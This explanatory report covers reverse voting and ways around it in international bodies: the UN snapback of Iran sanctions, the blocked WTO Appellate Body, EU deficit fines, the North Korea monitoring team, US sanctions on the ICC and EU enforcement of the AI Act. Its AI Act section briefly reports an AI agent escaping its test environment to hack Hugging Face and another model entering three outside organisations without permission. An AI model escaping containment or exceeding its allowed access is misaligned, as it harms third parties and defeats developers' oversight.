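4. If the draft fails, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again once the 30 days are over.

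The complaining state can stop the process by telling the Council that the problem is resolved. Otherwise the sanctions return without any further decision, and nobody has to prove the violation first.

A resolution still needed nine votes and no veto to pass, but it was now needed to continue the sanctions relief rather than to impose the sanctions. A veto would therefore bring the sanctions back instead of blocking them, as three hypothetical Council votes show.

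| Division of the Council | Ordinary draft to impose sanctions | Snapback draft to continue relief |
|---|---|---|
| 14 members want sanctions, Russia does not | Russia vetoes it: no sanctions | It gets 1 vote: sanctions return |
| 14 members want relief, France does not | It gets 1 vote: no sanctions | France vetoes it: sanctions return |
| 8 members want sanctions, 7 want relief, and no permanent member votes no | It gets 8 votes: no sanctions | It gets 7 votes: sanctions return |

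Either France or Britain could restore the sanctions on its own by making the complaint and then vetoing the draft resolution. Germany could also complain, but it needed a permanent member to cast the veto or at least seven Council members to withhold their support.

Snapback required no change to the UN Charter, so it avoided the obstacle that had defeated plans to abolish the veto. Russia and China voted for Resolution 2231, which passed unanimously, and so consented in advance to any later return of the sanctions.

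The same resolution also contained a reverse vote that favoured Iran. When the deal's joint commission recommended a sale of nuclear-related goods to Iran, the sale counted as approved unless the Council rejected it within five working days. A Russian or Chinese veto of that rejection would have protected the sale, because reverse voting favours whichever side benefits when the Council cannot agree.

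### Why the clause could not reach a permanent member

On paper, a participant could complain about any other participant, including the United States, but the only penalty was the return of sanctions on Iran. When the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, a complaint from Iran could only have led to a vote that restored UN sanctions on Iran.

Russia and China therefore gave up some of their power to protect an ally but could still fully protect themselves. The clause was also due to expire in October 2025, and another paragraph stated that the deal set no precedent for any other state.

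A snapback clause could in theory work against a permanent member. Suppose the Council had already adopted sanctions on Russia and suspended them on condition that Russia kept an agreement. After a complaint, Russia could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning, because continuing the suspension would require nine votes and any of the other four permanent members could veto it. But Russia would first have to let the Council adopt the sanctions. From then on, a single hostile permanent member could bring them into force by stating that it believed Russia had cheated. No permanent member has accepted such a risk, and even one that expected to keep its promises would have reason to refuse.

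### The complaint of August 2025

The United States first tried to use the clause in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Most other Council members dismissed the attempt because they no longer considered the United States a participant. In September, Washington announced that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other government agreed, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. The clause provided no way to decide who was entitled to complain, so the outcome depended on whether other governments were willing to recognise the complaint.

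Britain, France and Germany had a better claim because they had never left the nuclear deal. On 28 August 2025 they notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. Their letter cited more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over forty times the agreed limit, according to *Iran* (2025), a briefing by the research organisation Security Council Report. They had offered to delay the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They also wanted to finish the process before October, when Russia would take over the Council's presidency.

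South Korea, then president of the Council, submitted the draft to continue sanctions relief. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, leaving it five votes short, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia and China then proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. The Council split the same way on that proposal on 26 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The old sanctions returned the next evening, New York time.

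The effect of reverse voting is unusually clear in these votes. If the nine opponents of relief had voted for an ordinary resolution imposing sanctions, it would have had exactly enough votes to pass, but Russia and China could have vetoed it. Under snapback, sanctions took effect despite their opposition, which no other reform had achieved in a vote on sanctions.

### Whether the sanctions are in force

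The restored resolutions prohibit Iran from enriching uranium and restrict its trade in arms and missile technology, its shipping and its finances. Russia, China and Iran maintain that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, so none of these measures applies.

Both sides rely on the same resolution. Paragraph 8 ends all UN measures after ten years, but paragraph 9 prevents this if the old sanctions have already returned through snapback. The dispute therefore depends on whether the European letter of August 2025 was valid. If it was, the sanctions returned three weeks before the expiry date and paragraph 8 never took effect.

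Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, argued that the three European governments had broken the deal and so lost the right to use it. Russia added that they had skipped the deal's dispute procedure, which gives the participants up to 35 days to settle a complaint before it goes to the Council. Araghchi's argument has some basis in fact. The Europeans kept national sanctions in place after October 2023, when the deal required the EU to end some of them, citing Iran's own breaches. They had also accepted in 2020 that a state could lose its right to complain because of its conduct, though in that case the state had left the deal altogether.

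Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification by a participant. The text supports this reading. The notifying participant need only believe that a violation has occurred, and the resolution "encourages" but does not require participants to use the deal's own procedures first. The Europeans therefore have the stronger case, but no court has ruled on it. France also told the Council that the UN Secretary-General had acknowledged the return of the sanctions, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

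### A committee without a chair

Snapback brought back the sanctions and, on the Western reading, the two bodies that had helped run them before 2015: the 1737 Committee, which is named after the resolution that created it and includes all fifteen Council members, and a panel of independent experts who investigate violations. Even before the September 2025 votes, Security Council Report noted predictions that Russia and China would contest these bodies next.

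They could do so easily in the committee, which works by consensus. Any of its fifteen members can block a decision, including the ten with no veto in the Council. Iran Daily's *UNSC president* reported that in December 2025 Slovenia's ambassador, then the Council's president, said setting up the committee "might be challenging" for this reason. The committee never got a chair.

The United States presided over the Council in March 2026 and tried to do the chair's work itself by drafting the committee's overdue report and adding a briefing to the Council's programme for the month. Russia and China refused to approve the programme or the report, but they could not stop the meeting because they lost the procedural vote on its agenda by eleven to two, with two abstentions. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* describes a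 meeting in which members mainly repeated their legal positions.

Colombia made a similar attempt in June and failed to get a report approved. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), its draft covered nine months in which the committee held no meetings. During that time, the United States proposed an update to the list of sanctioned people and companies, and the UN Secretariat proposed eight experts for the panel. The committee approved neither, apparently because Russia and China were opposed. If nobody can update the list, sanctions become easier to evade each year, as companies change their names or new ones take over their business.

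The dispute over the Iran committee's chair also kept the Council from agreeing on the 2026 chairs of its other subsidiary bodies, including committees that had nothing to do with Iran. In February the Council's president had to forward a report about Islamic State and al-Qaida because the committee responsible had no chair (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council*, 2026). Pakistan had suggested settling the other posts separately, but by August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months (Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026). Blocking one committee therefore had serious consequences for the other members of the Council as well as for those blocking it.

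### The veto of 17 September 2026

The panel's mandate was due to run out on 26 September 2026, and only a new resolution could renew it. The American draft won eleven votes, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, but Russia and China vetoed it. The committee survived because it has no fixed term; The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes this difference. Under Resolution 2231, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to stop them, but renewing the panel still took an ordinary vote, which a permanent member could veto.

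The veto ended a panel that had no members, because Russia and China had already rejected all eight candidates. It still removed any prospect of independent UN reports on who was breaking the sanctions. According to Mehr News Agency, Russia's ambassador gave a consistent legal reason, saying that the old resolutions had never returned and that a panel to monitor them would therefore be illegitimate.

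Russia may also have used its veto to protect itself as well as its ally Iran. The American diplomat Tammy Bruce accused Russia of violating the restored resolutions by repeatedly acquiring short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. These claims come from one side in the dispute, and the veto removed the body that could have checked them.

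After the vote, the American delegation told the Council that it would stop trying to fill the panel and would instead seek a committee chair and an updated sanctions list, both of which still need Russian and Chinese consent. The General Assembly discussed the veto on 1 October, as it must after every veto. Britain said there that the panel "will no longer operate" but that the sanctions still bound every UN member, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reported that the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, announced plans for an independent multinational panel outside the Council. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* noted that he did not explain how it would work.

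### Who applies the sanctions

With no panel, the best evidence of enforcement comes from national governments. The EU reinstated its own sanctions on 29 September 2025, two days after snapback, and Turkey froze the assets of listed Iranians and Iranian companies that week. By June 2026 the 1737 Committee had received thirteen requests for exemptions from the asset freeze and objected to none. Governments have little reason to request an exemption from a freeze they ignore, so at least some were applying it.

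On the first anniversary of snapback, the United States and other members of the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group of countries that cooperate to intercept weapons shipments, promised to keep enforcing the UN restrictions on Iran and to share information faster. The Greek news site Madata reported the statement in *ΗΠΑ και σύμμαχοι επιμένουν στους περιορισμούς του ΟΗΕ κατά του Ιράν* (2026). Russia and China refuse to apply the sanctions, and the Council cannot force them to because either could veto a penalty for refusing.

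It is hard to say how much the UN sanctions have added to the pressure on Iran. American measures have hit Iran's oil exports hardest, and the UN sanctions never banned those. The US Navy began blockading Iran in April 2026, stopped in June and resumed on 14 July. Ynet's *Breakthrough ahead?* reports that by November the American military estimated it had prevented more than $25 billion of crude oil exports. The restored resolutions do not authorise a blockade, and the United States could have imposed one without them.

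The sanctions did not bring inspectors back either. On 9 September 2025, during the 30-day period, Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA on resuming cooperation. It ended the agreement that November, after the sanctions returned and the agency's Board passed another critical resolution. Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat any snapback as grounds to stop carrying out the deal, and Resolution 2231 recorded the warning. An automatic penalty may therefore be most useful as a threat, and the Europeans had little left to threaten Iran with once the 30 days were over.

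### Trade rulings that a loser cannot block

Snapback covered one country for ten years, whereas the WTO has applied reverse voting to all its members, including the United States, China and the EU, for more than three decades.

Under the earlier trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a panel of experts judged a complaint, and the member governments then had to approve its report by consensus, so the losing country could block it by objecting. In 1993 and 1994 the European Community blocked two reports against its rules on banana imports.

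Under the GATT, a single member's objection could block a ruling. The WTO reversed that rule when it replaced the GATT as the forum for trade disputes in 1995. Its members now adopt a report unless all of them, including the country that won the case, agree to reject it, so objections from 165 of the 166 members would not stop it. The same test applies when a complainant asks for a panel or for permission to retaliate.

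The European Community lost the banana dispute again in 1997, and this time it could not block the report. When it failed to comply fully, the United States won the right to put tariffs on $191 million worth of European goods a year, and the two sides reached a settlement in 2001. In 2003, the WTO ruled against the United States over its steel tariffs. President George W. Bush lifted them that December, shortly before the EU was due to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. Reverse voting can therefore bind even the strongest states, at least where a powerful opponent is ready to carry out the penalty.

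### How the United States stopped the appeals

A country that lost before a WTO panel could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges who served four-year terms, renewable once. Three judges heard each case, and WTO members adopted the rulings under the reverse rule. But appointing a judge still required ordinary consensus, so any member could block an appointment.

The Obama administration used this power in 2016 to stop the reappointment of a South Korean judge whose decisions it disliked. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving too few to hear a new appeal. The Biden administration continued the block. About 130 members have supported a proposal to start filling the vacancies, and the United States has rejected it more than eighty times.

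American officials complained that the judges missed their 90-day deadline, treated their own earlier rulings as binding and created obligations that governments had never accepted, especially on tariffs against unfairly cheap imports. Several other members agreed with parts of this. The American response was also a foreseeable result of reverse voting, because governments that can no longer reject a ruling they consider wrong have more reason to control who makes the rulings. The United States had no practical way to overturn a single decision, so it used its power to block the appointment of judges, which could stop all rulings.

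The loss of the judges also disabled the reverse vote. Members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a body without judges stays pending indefinitely. A losing country can therefore appeal "into the void", as trade lawyers put it, and block the ruling by itself, as losing countries could under the GATT. In December 2022 panels found that American steel and aluminium tariffs, which Washington had justified on national security grounds, broke WTO rules. The United States appealed in January 2023, and the reports have had no legal effect since. Indonesia used the same method in December 2022 after losing a case the EU had brought against its ban on nickel exports.

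A group of members led by the EU created a substitute in 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members, which now include China, Japan, Brazil, Canada and Britain, promise to send appeals against one another to arbitrators, whose awards are binding. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled for the EU and against China in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped companies from enforcing their patents abroad. But the arrangement binds only its members, and the United States and India have not joined.

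### Antigua against the United States

Even when the Appellate Body was working, a small country could win a case and find the penalty almost useless. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, had built an online gambling industry that served American customers. In 2003 it complained that US laws against cross-border betting broke an American promise to open the market for such services. The Appellate Body largely agreed in 2005, and another panel found in 2007 that the United States had not complied.

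The WTO can only allow the winner of a dispute to withdraw trade benefits from the loser, usually by raising tariffs; it cannot fine a country. Almost half of Antigua's imports came from the United States, so tariffs on them would have raised prices for Antiguans. American exporters would hardly have noticed, because Antigua bought less than 0.02% of what they sold abroad.

Antigua therefore asked to suspend its protection of American copyrights and trademarks, and claimed losses of $3.4 billion a year. The United States put the figure at $500,000. In December 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to suspend protections worth up to $21 million a year. WTO members gave formal permission in January 2013, and Antigua discussed setting up a website to sell American films and music without paying their owners. American officials warned that such "government-authorized piracy" would hurt the chances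 of a settlement. Antigua never carried out the plan.

Meanwhile, the United States had found a way to change the rule. In 2007 it announced that it would withdraw its promise on gambling services. WTO rules allow this if the country compensates the members affected. The United States agreed on compensation with the EU, Japan, Canada and others, but not with Antigua.

The same threat worked for Brazil, a larger country. Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies and in 2009 got permission to retaliate, partly by suspending patents and copyrights. The next year the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and in 2014 it ended the dispute with a final payment of $300 million. Antigua had the same legal right, but its market was too small for American companies to fear losing money there.

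### Budget fines that nobody proposed

EU countries promised in the 1990s to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income. For countries that use the euro, repeated violations could lead to fines. The European Commission would recommend each step, and the other countries' finance ministers would approve it by a weighted majority.

France and Germany both broke the limit for several years. In November 2003 the Commission recommended moving both closer to a fine. Neither could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. With the help of Italy and several others, they blocked the majority the Commission needed, and the ministers put both cases on hold. The EU's Court of Justice annulled that decision the next year but confirmed that ministers could not be forced to adopt a recommendation. In 2005 governments loosened the rules.

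The euro crisis persuaded governments to make fines harder to block. Under a 2011 law, a fine recommended by the Commission would take effect unless a weighted majority of ministers rejected it within ten days. If this rule had covered the recommendations of 2003, France and Germany would have needed a majority to reject them, rather than just enough votes to prevent a majority from approving them.

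The first serious test came in July 2016, when ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits. Each faced a fine of up to 0.2% of its annual output. The Commission recommended cancelling both fines, citing the difficult economy and the two governments' reforms, and the ministers agreed. Leniency may have made economic sense, since a fine would have enlarged the deficits it was meant to punish. But the Commission had also given France, a much stronger country, more time to meet the limit. Its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, answered "because it is France" when he was asked in May 2016 to explain that decision.

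The EU has never fined a government for its deficit, but it has fined Spain and Austria over false debt statistics, so it can punish a member when the violation is clear and the sum is small. Reverse voting made it much harder for governments to reject a fine, which gave them more reason to persuade the Commission not to recommend one.

### The decisions left under the old rules

In all three systems, obstruction moved to a decision that the drafters had left under the old rules.

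| System | Decision under reverse voting | Where the obstruction moved | Who could obstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions on Iran | Return of the sanctions | Committee chair, choice of experts, renewal of the panel | Any Council member in the committee; any permanent member on renewal |
| WTO | Adoption of rulings, right to retaliate | Appointment of appeal judges | Any WTO member |
| EU budget rules | Approval of fines | Recommendation of a fine | The Commission |

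Drafters could have protected some of these decisions too, using rules like those in other parts of the same systems. The 1737 Committee outlived the panel because nobody had to renew it. WTO panels still hear cases because the director-general appoints the panellists if the two sides cannot agree on them within 20 days. A similar fallback for appeal judges, or a rule that judges stay in office until members choose their successors, would have prevented the United States from closing the Appellate Body by doing nothing.

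Stronger guarantees might also have kept some states from joining, and a state that can no longer obstruct a regime from within can still leave it. The American block shows how much a powerful government can value some control over the people who judge it, and Russia and China accepted snapback in a form that lasted only ten years.

Whatever the voting rule, governments must still be willing to make a complaint or apply a penalty. Iran's case got through the Council because three governments were willing to accuse it, and the sanctions have an effect mainly where national authorities enforce them. Antigua had a final ruling against the United States and formal permission to retaliate, but still could not make it comply.

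## Acting outside a blocked body, and retaliation against those who enforce

When a great power blocks the Security Council, other governments can still monitor, prosecute or fine on their own authority. A veto cannot stop these measures, so a strong state that objects has to put pressure on the people and governments carrying them out.

### A replacement for the North Korea panel

The Security Council created its panel of experts on North Korea in 2009. The UN Secretary-General appointed the experts, who numbered eight in the panel's later years and by custom included nationals of all five permanent members of the Council. They questioned governments and companies, made field visits and reported to the Council twice a year.

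China abstained when Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, according to tportal's *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*, a Croatian news report. Russia had wanted the Council to put an expiry date on the sanctions themselves, and most other members refused. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April. In the panel's last days, experts who had travelled to Ukraine reported that missile debris found in Kharkiv came from a North Korean weapon.

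That October, eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the work. Its members are the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea.

| | UN Panel of Experts, 2009–2024 | MSMT, since October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Eight experts, including a Russian and a Chinese national | Eleven governments, all allies or close partners of the United States |
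| Mandate | A Council resolution, renewed every year | An agreement among the eleven |
| Access | Government submissions, written questions and field visits; the Council urged all states to cooperate | Members' own information and public sources; no Council call on other states to cooperate |
| Reports | Two a year, to the Council | Three by September 2026, published by the members |

The MSMT's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, including arms transfers and Russia's training of North Korean troops. The second, that October, covered North Korea's hacking and IT workers. According to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*, the second report found that North Korea had stolen at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025, most of it from a single cryptocurrency exchange.

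The third is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). It estimates that North Korea earned $450 million to $800 million in 2025 from workers abroad, despite the Council's 2019 deadline for sending them home. Russia disguises some of them as students, and some build military drones in Russian factories. The team gave 35 countries a chance to respond before publication.

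The wide ranges in the MSMT's estimates also show how little it can see inside the two main host countries. It estimates that there are between 35,600 and 101,280 workers, including 20,000 to 70,000 in China. The old panel could not inspect Chinese factories at will either, but it could put questions to Beijing in the Council's name.

The greater loss is neutrality. A government with no stake in the dispute might reasonably give less weight to a report by eleven American partners than to one that a Russian and a Chinese expert had helped to write. The MSMT's members recognise this. Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026) reproduces a joint statement in which they asked the Council to restore the panel as it was. North Korea called the MSMT a "bogus group" with no legal basis, according to TRT World's *N Korea slams monitoring group's report on its military cooperation with Russia*,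 but its opinion of any monitor counts for little because it also rejects the UN sanctions themselves.

The panel's wider membership also had a drawback. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the experts to remove evidence of Russian violations from a report. Russia has no such influence over the MSMT and cannot veto its renewal.

The team's findings can also support national penalties. In October 2026 its members and the EU issued a statement that drew on the reports and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's hacking and overseas labour, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). The reports may not have caused the sanctions, since these governments had penalised North Korean hackers for years. The eleven members also cannot make China or Russia send the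 workers home, and about 10,000 more arrived in China between January 2025 and January 2026.

### A court that can act without the Council

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and, under narrow conditions, aggression. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, has 125 parties, including Britain and France but not the United States, Russia, China or Israel.

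A member state can refer a situation to the International Criminal Court, or the prosecutor can open an investigation with the judges' approval. In either case, the court has jurisdiction over members' nationals and over anyone who commits a crime on a member's territory, according to Arab News' *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*. The Security Council can also refer a situation in a country that has not joined. It did so for Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011, but Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014.

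The court reached the leaders of two non-members through its jurisdiction over territory. Ukraine accepted its authority over crimes on Ukrainian soil years before becoming a full member in 2025, and Palestine joined in 2015. The United States argues that a treaty cannot bind a country that never agreed to it, so the court should try only nationals of member states. The court's defenders answer that a foreigner who commits a crime in France can already be tried by a French judge, and that France may hand that power to an international court. This argument is persuasive for ordinary soldiers but weaker for a serving president or prime minister, because national courts normally have to respect a foreign leader's immunity. Article 27 of the Rome Statute removes that immunity, but lawyers dispute whether member states could give up an immunity that belongs to a non-member.

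Under Article 16 of the Rome Statute, the Council can also defer an investigation or prosecution by the court for twelve months, and can renew the deferral. An early draft would have required the court to get the Council's permission before taking up a situation the Council was already handling. Under the final text, a case goes ahead unless the Council acts to stop it, as in reverse voting. Russia would need nine votes to defer the case against its president, and the United States, Britain or France could veto the attempt. Russia or China could likewise veto an American attempt to defer the case against Israel's prime minister.

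The United States nevertheless obtained a deferral by threatening UN peacekeeping. In June 2002 it vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia and made clear that it could block other peacekeeping missions too. Two weeks later the Council deferred, for a year, any case against peacekeepers from countries that had not joined the International Criminal Court. It renewed the deferral in 2003, but the United States gave up seeking another renewal in 2004, after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners in Iraq had cost it support. Kenya had less to bargain with, and when African states sought a deferral for its president and deputy president in 2013, they got seven votes, two short of the number required.

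### Warrants for Putin and Netanyahu

In March 2023 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Russian President Vladimir Putin over the deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine. In November 2024 it issued warrants for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over crimes including the use of starvation as a weapon in Gaza. Both governments deny the accusations and reject the court's jurisdiction.

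The ICC has no police, so it depends on its members to arrest suspects, and their record with the Putin and Netanyahu warrants is poor. Mongolia received Putin in September 2024 and did not arrest him. Tajikistan has failed to arrest him twice, and on 20 November 2026 it gave notice that it was leaving the court, according to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026). Hungary welcomed Netanyahu in April 2025 and announced its withdrawal during the visit. France said Netanyahu had immunity because Israel is not a member, though it had not applied that reasoning to Putin.

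Judges ruled that Mongolia and Hungary had broken their obligations, but the court can only report such failures to its members, who cannot impose a serious penalty. The warrants have still limited where the two leaders can safely travel. In 2023 Putin stayed away from a summit in South Africa, where a local court case had pressured the government to arrest him.

The court does better against suspects who have no powerful protector. In March 2025 the Philippines arrested its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, whose family had fallen out with his successor, and sent him to The Hague. His trial over killings in his "war on drugs" opened there on 30 November 2026.

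### American sanctions on judges and the court

In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on anyone who helps the International Criminal Court pursue Americans or citizens of allies that have not accepted its jurisdiction. The administration has since sanctioned more and more people under the order. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* gives dates for most of these steps.

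| Date | Target | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Karim Khan, then the prosecutor | Investigations of Americans and Israelis |
| June 2025 | Four judges | The Netanyahu warrant and an investigation of US forces in Afghanistan |
| August 2025 | Two judges and both deputy prosecutors | The same two cases |
| September 2025 | Three Palestinian human rights groups | Supporting action against Israelis |
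| December 2025 | Two judges | Proceedings against Israelis, including a vote to reject Israel's appeal |
| August 2026 | The court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer | Cases against officials whose governments had not consented |
| October 2026 | The court itself | Its claim to jurisdiction over Americans |

The December sanctions show most directly that the administration is punishing judges for their rulings. On 15 December the appeals judges rejected Israel's attempt to invalidate the warrants. Three days later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sanctioned two of them and cited their votes with the majority, according to TRT World's *'Flagrant attack': ICC condemns US sanctions against two judges*.

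International Criminal Court officials under US sanctions cannot enter the United States or use its financial system, and companies elsewhere often refuse to serve them. Judge Kimberly Prost, a Canadian, lost her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. By August 2026 the sanctions covered nine of the court's 18 judges, according to WTOP News' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026).

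The listing of the whole court on 9 October 2026 goes much further, freezing ICC assets under American control and forbidding Americans to deal with the court. The listing is already in force, although some news reports say that the sanctions start in April 2027. A temporary licence allows most routine business until 7 April 2027, and separate licences cover software, pensions and some dealings involving detainees. The State Department described the six months as time for member states to address American concerns. Rubio also reminded allies that belong to the court that they rely on American troops for their defence, according to *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (The Jewish Press, 2026).

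The court has been preparing to operate without American suppliers. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*, drawing on the Associated Press and the news site JusticeInfo, reports that the court has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software, ended a contract with a French insurer and paid part of its staff's 2026 salaries in advance. It still needs a bank, and diplomats are discussing whether the European Central Bank could handle its money. A project to provide victims with medical care also fell more than a year behind because a partner organisation pulled out over the sanctions.

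In September, member states moved their annual assembly from New York to The Hague because officials under sanctions might have been unable to attend. Libnanews' *CPI* notes that they decided this before the whole court was put under sanctions.

### What the pressure has changed

The judges have not given way on the cases that angered the United States. They rejected Israel's appeal after the administration sanctioned six of their colleagues, and the warrants for Netanyahu and Putin still stand. Three judges are suing the American government, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

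An earlier decision by Khan is harder to interpret. The first Trump administration sanctioned his predecessor as prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, in 2020 over the Afghanistan investigation, and the Biden administration lifted the sanctions in April 2021. That September Khan announced that he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State and give American forces lower priority, citing limited resources and the scale of those groups' crimes. This explanation is plausible because the Taliban had just retaken Kabul, but his choice was also the one Washington had wanted.

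Member states are more exposed than the judges. Diplomats at the 2026 assembly discussed limiting the prosecution of sitting heads of state and exempting soldiers on international missions, but they thought blanket immunity for nationals of non-members was unlikely. They would probably not be discussing these changes now if the United States had not set a deadline. Any amendment would still be slow, because it needs the support of two-thirds of the members and then ratification. Infokava cites an estimate that a vote could not happen before December 2027, eight months after the licence expires.

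Japan, a US ally, has supported the court while seeking a compromise. It is the court's largest contributor and has offered to pay its 2027 share early. Its state minister for foreign affairs told the assembly that sanctions on the court were incompatible with Japan's position, but he also called for reform of the prosecutor's office and dialogue with the United States, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Proposes Reform of ICC Prosecutor Office*.

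Seven countries decided to leave the court in the year before the assembly, and American pressure does not explain all seven decisions. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger have military governments friendly to Russia, and they announced their departure long before Washington began urging members to leave in July 2026. Tajikistan had its own dispute with the court over Putin. The American campaign more plausibly influenced Chad and Venezuela, which announced their withdrawals within weeks after it began. Venezuela's government had aligned itself with Washington after American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro, according to Gulf News' *US sanctions ICC chief Tomoko Akane of Japan*.

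The member states also removed Khan from office in July 2026 for serious misconduct and breach of duty. Washington had wanted him gone, but those grounds were unrelated to its complaints about the court, so his removal is not evidence that the sanctions worked.

Russia has also retaliated, by issuing arrest warrants for senior court officials. They can largely avoid arrest by staying out of Russia and countries close to it. American sanctions are much harder to avoid, because the court and its staff depend on dollars, American software and banks that fear losing access to the United States.

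On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, Russia and China said jointly that the ICC and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction" (JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue ‘peace declaration’ at historic summit*). The declaration is not binding and leaves the ICC's warrant for Putin in place. But three permanent members that often veto one another's proposals have jointly opposed a court that can prosecute their officials without their consent.

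### American AI companies and European law

The European Union has more leverage than the court because American technology companies want to sell there. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to reduce risks and, in serious cases, restrict the model or remove it from the European market.

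The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set concerned safety and security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Arab48's Arabic news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي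 الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), recipients of the August requests included Chinese companies, which makes it harder to present the campaign as an attack on American business alone.

On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The requests followed incidents in the summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. The Commission had found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

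Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, not models in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules would apply once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as one had in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). No court has ruled on the question. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could do little about a dangerous model that its developer had never sold, even without considering the Act's national-security exclusion.

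A request for information is a preliminary step and does not mean that a company has broken the law. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a violation or a fine under these rules. That is weak evidence of American influence, because the Commission's powers under the rules were only four months old. In an earlier case under another digital law, it took two years to fine the social network X after opening proceedings.

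### American threats and European decisions

The threats against EU digital rules began well before the Commission could fine anyone over an AI model. In 2025 they mainly targeted digital taxes, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. The Digital Markets Act regulates how the largest platforms treat competitors and users, and the Digital Services Act covers illegal content and other risks online.

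- On 21 February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations that he considered unfair to American companies.
- On 25 August he threatened additional tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes or rules he called discriminatory.
- On 16 December the US Trade Representative's office named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions.
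- On 23 December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four campaigners from entering the United States.

The Commission answered that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate its own market, and it kept issuing fines. In 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April, Google €2.95 billion over advertising technology in September, and X €120 million in December. In July 2026 it fined Google another €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

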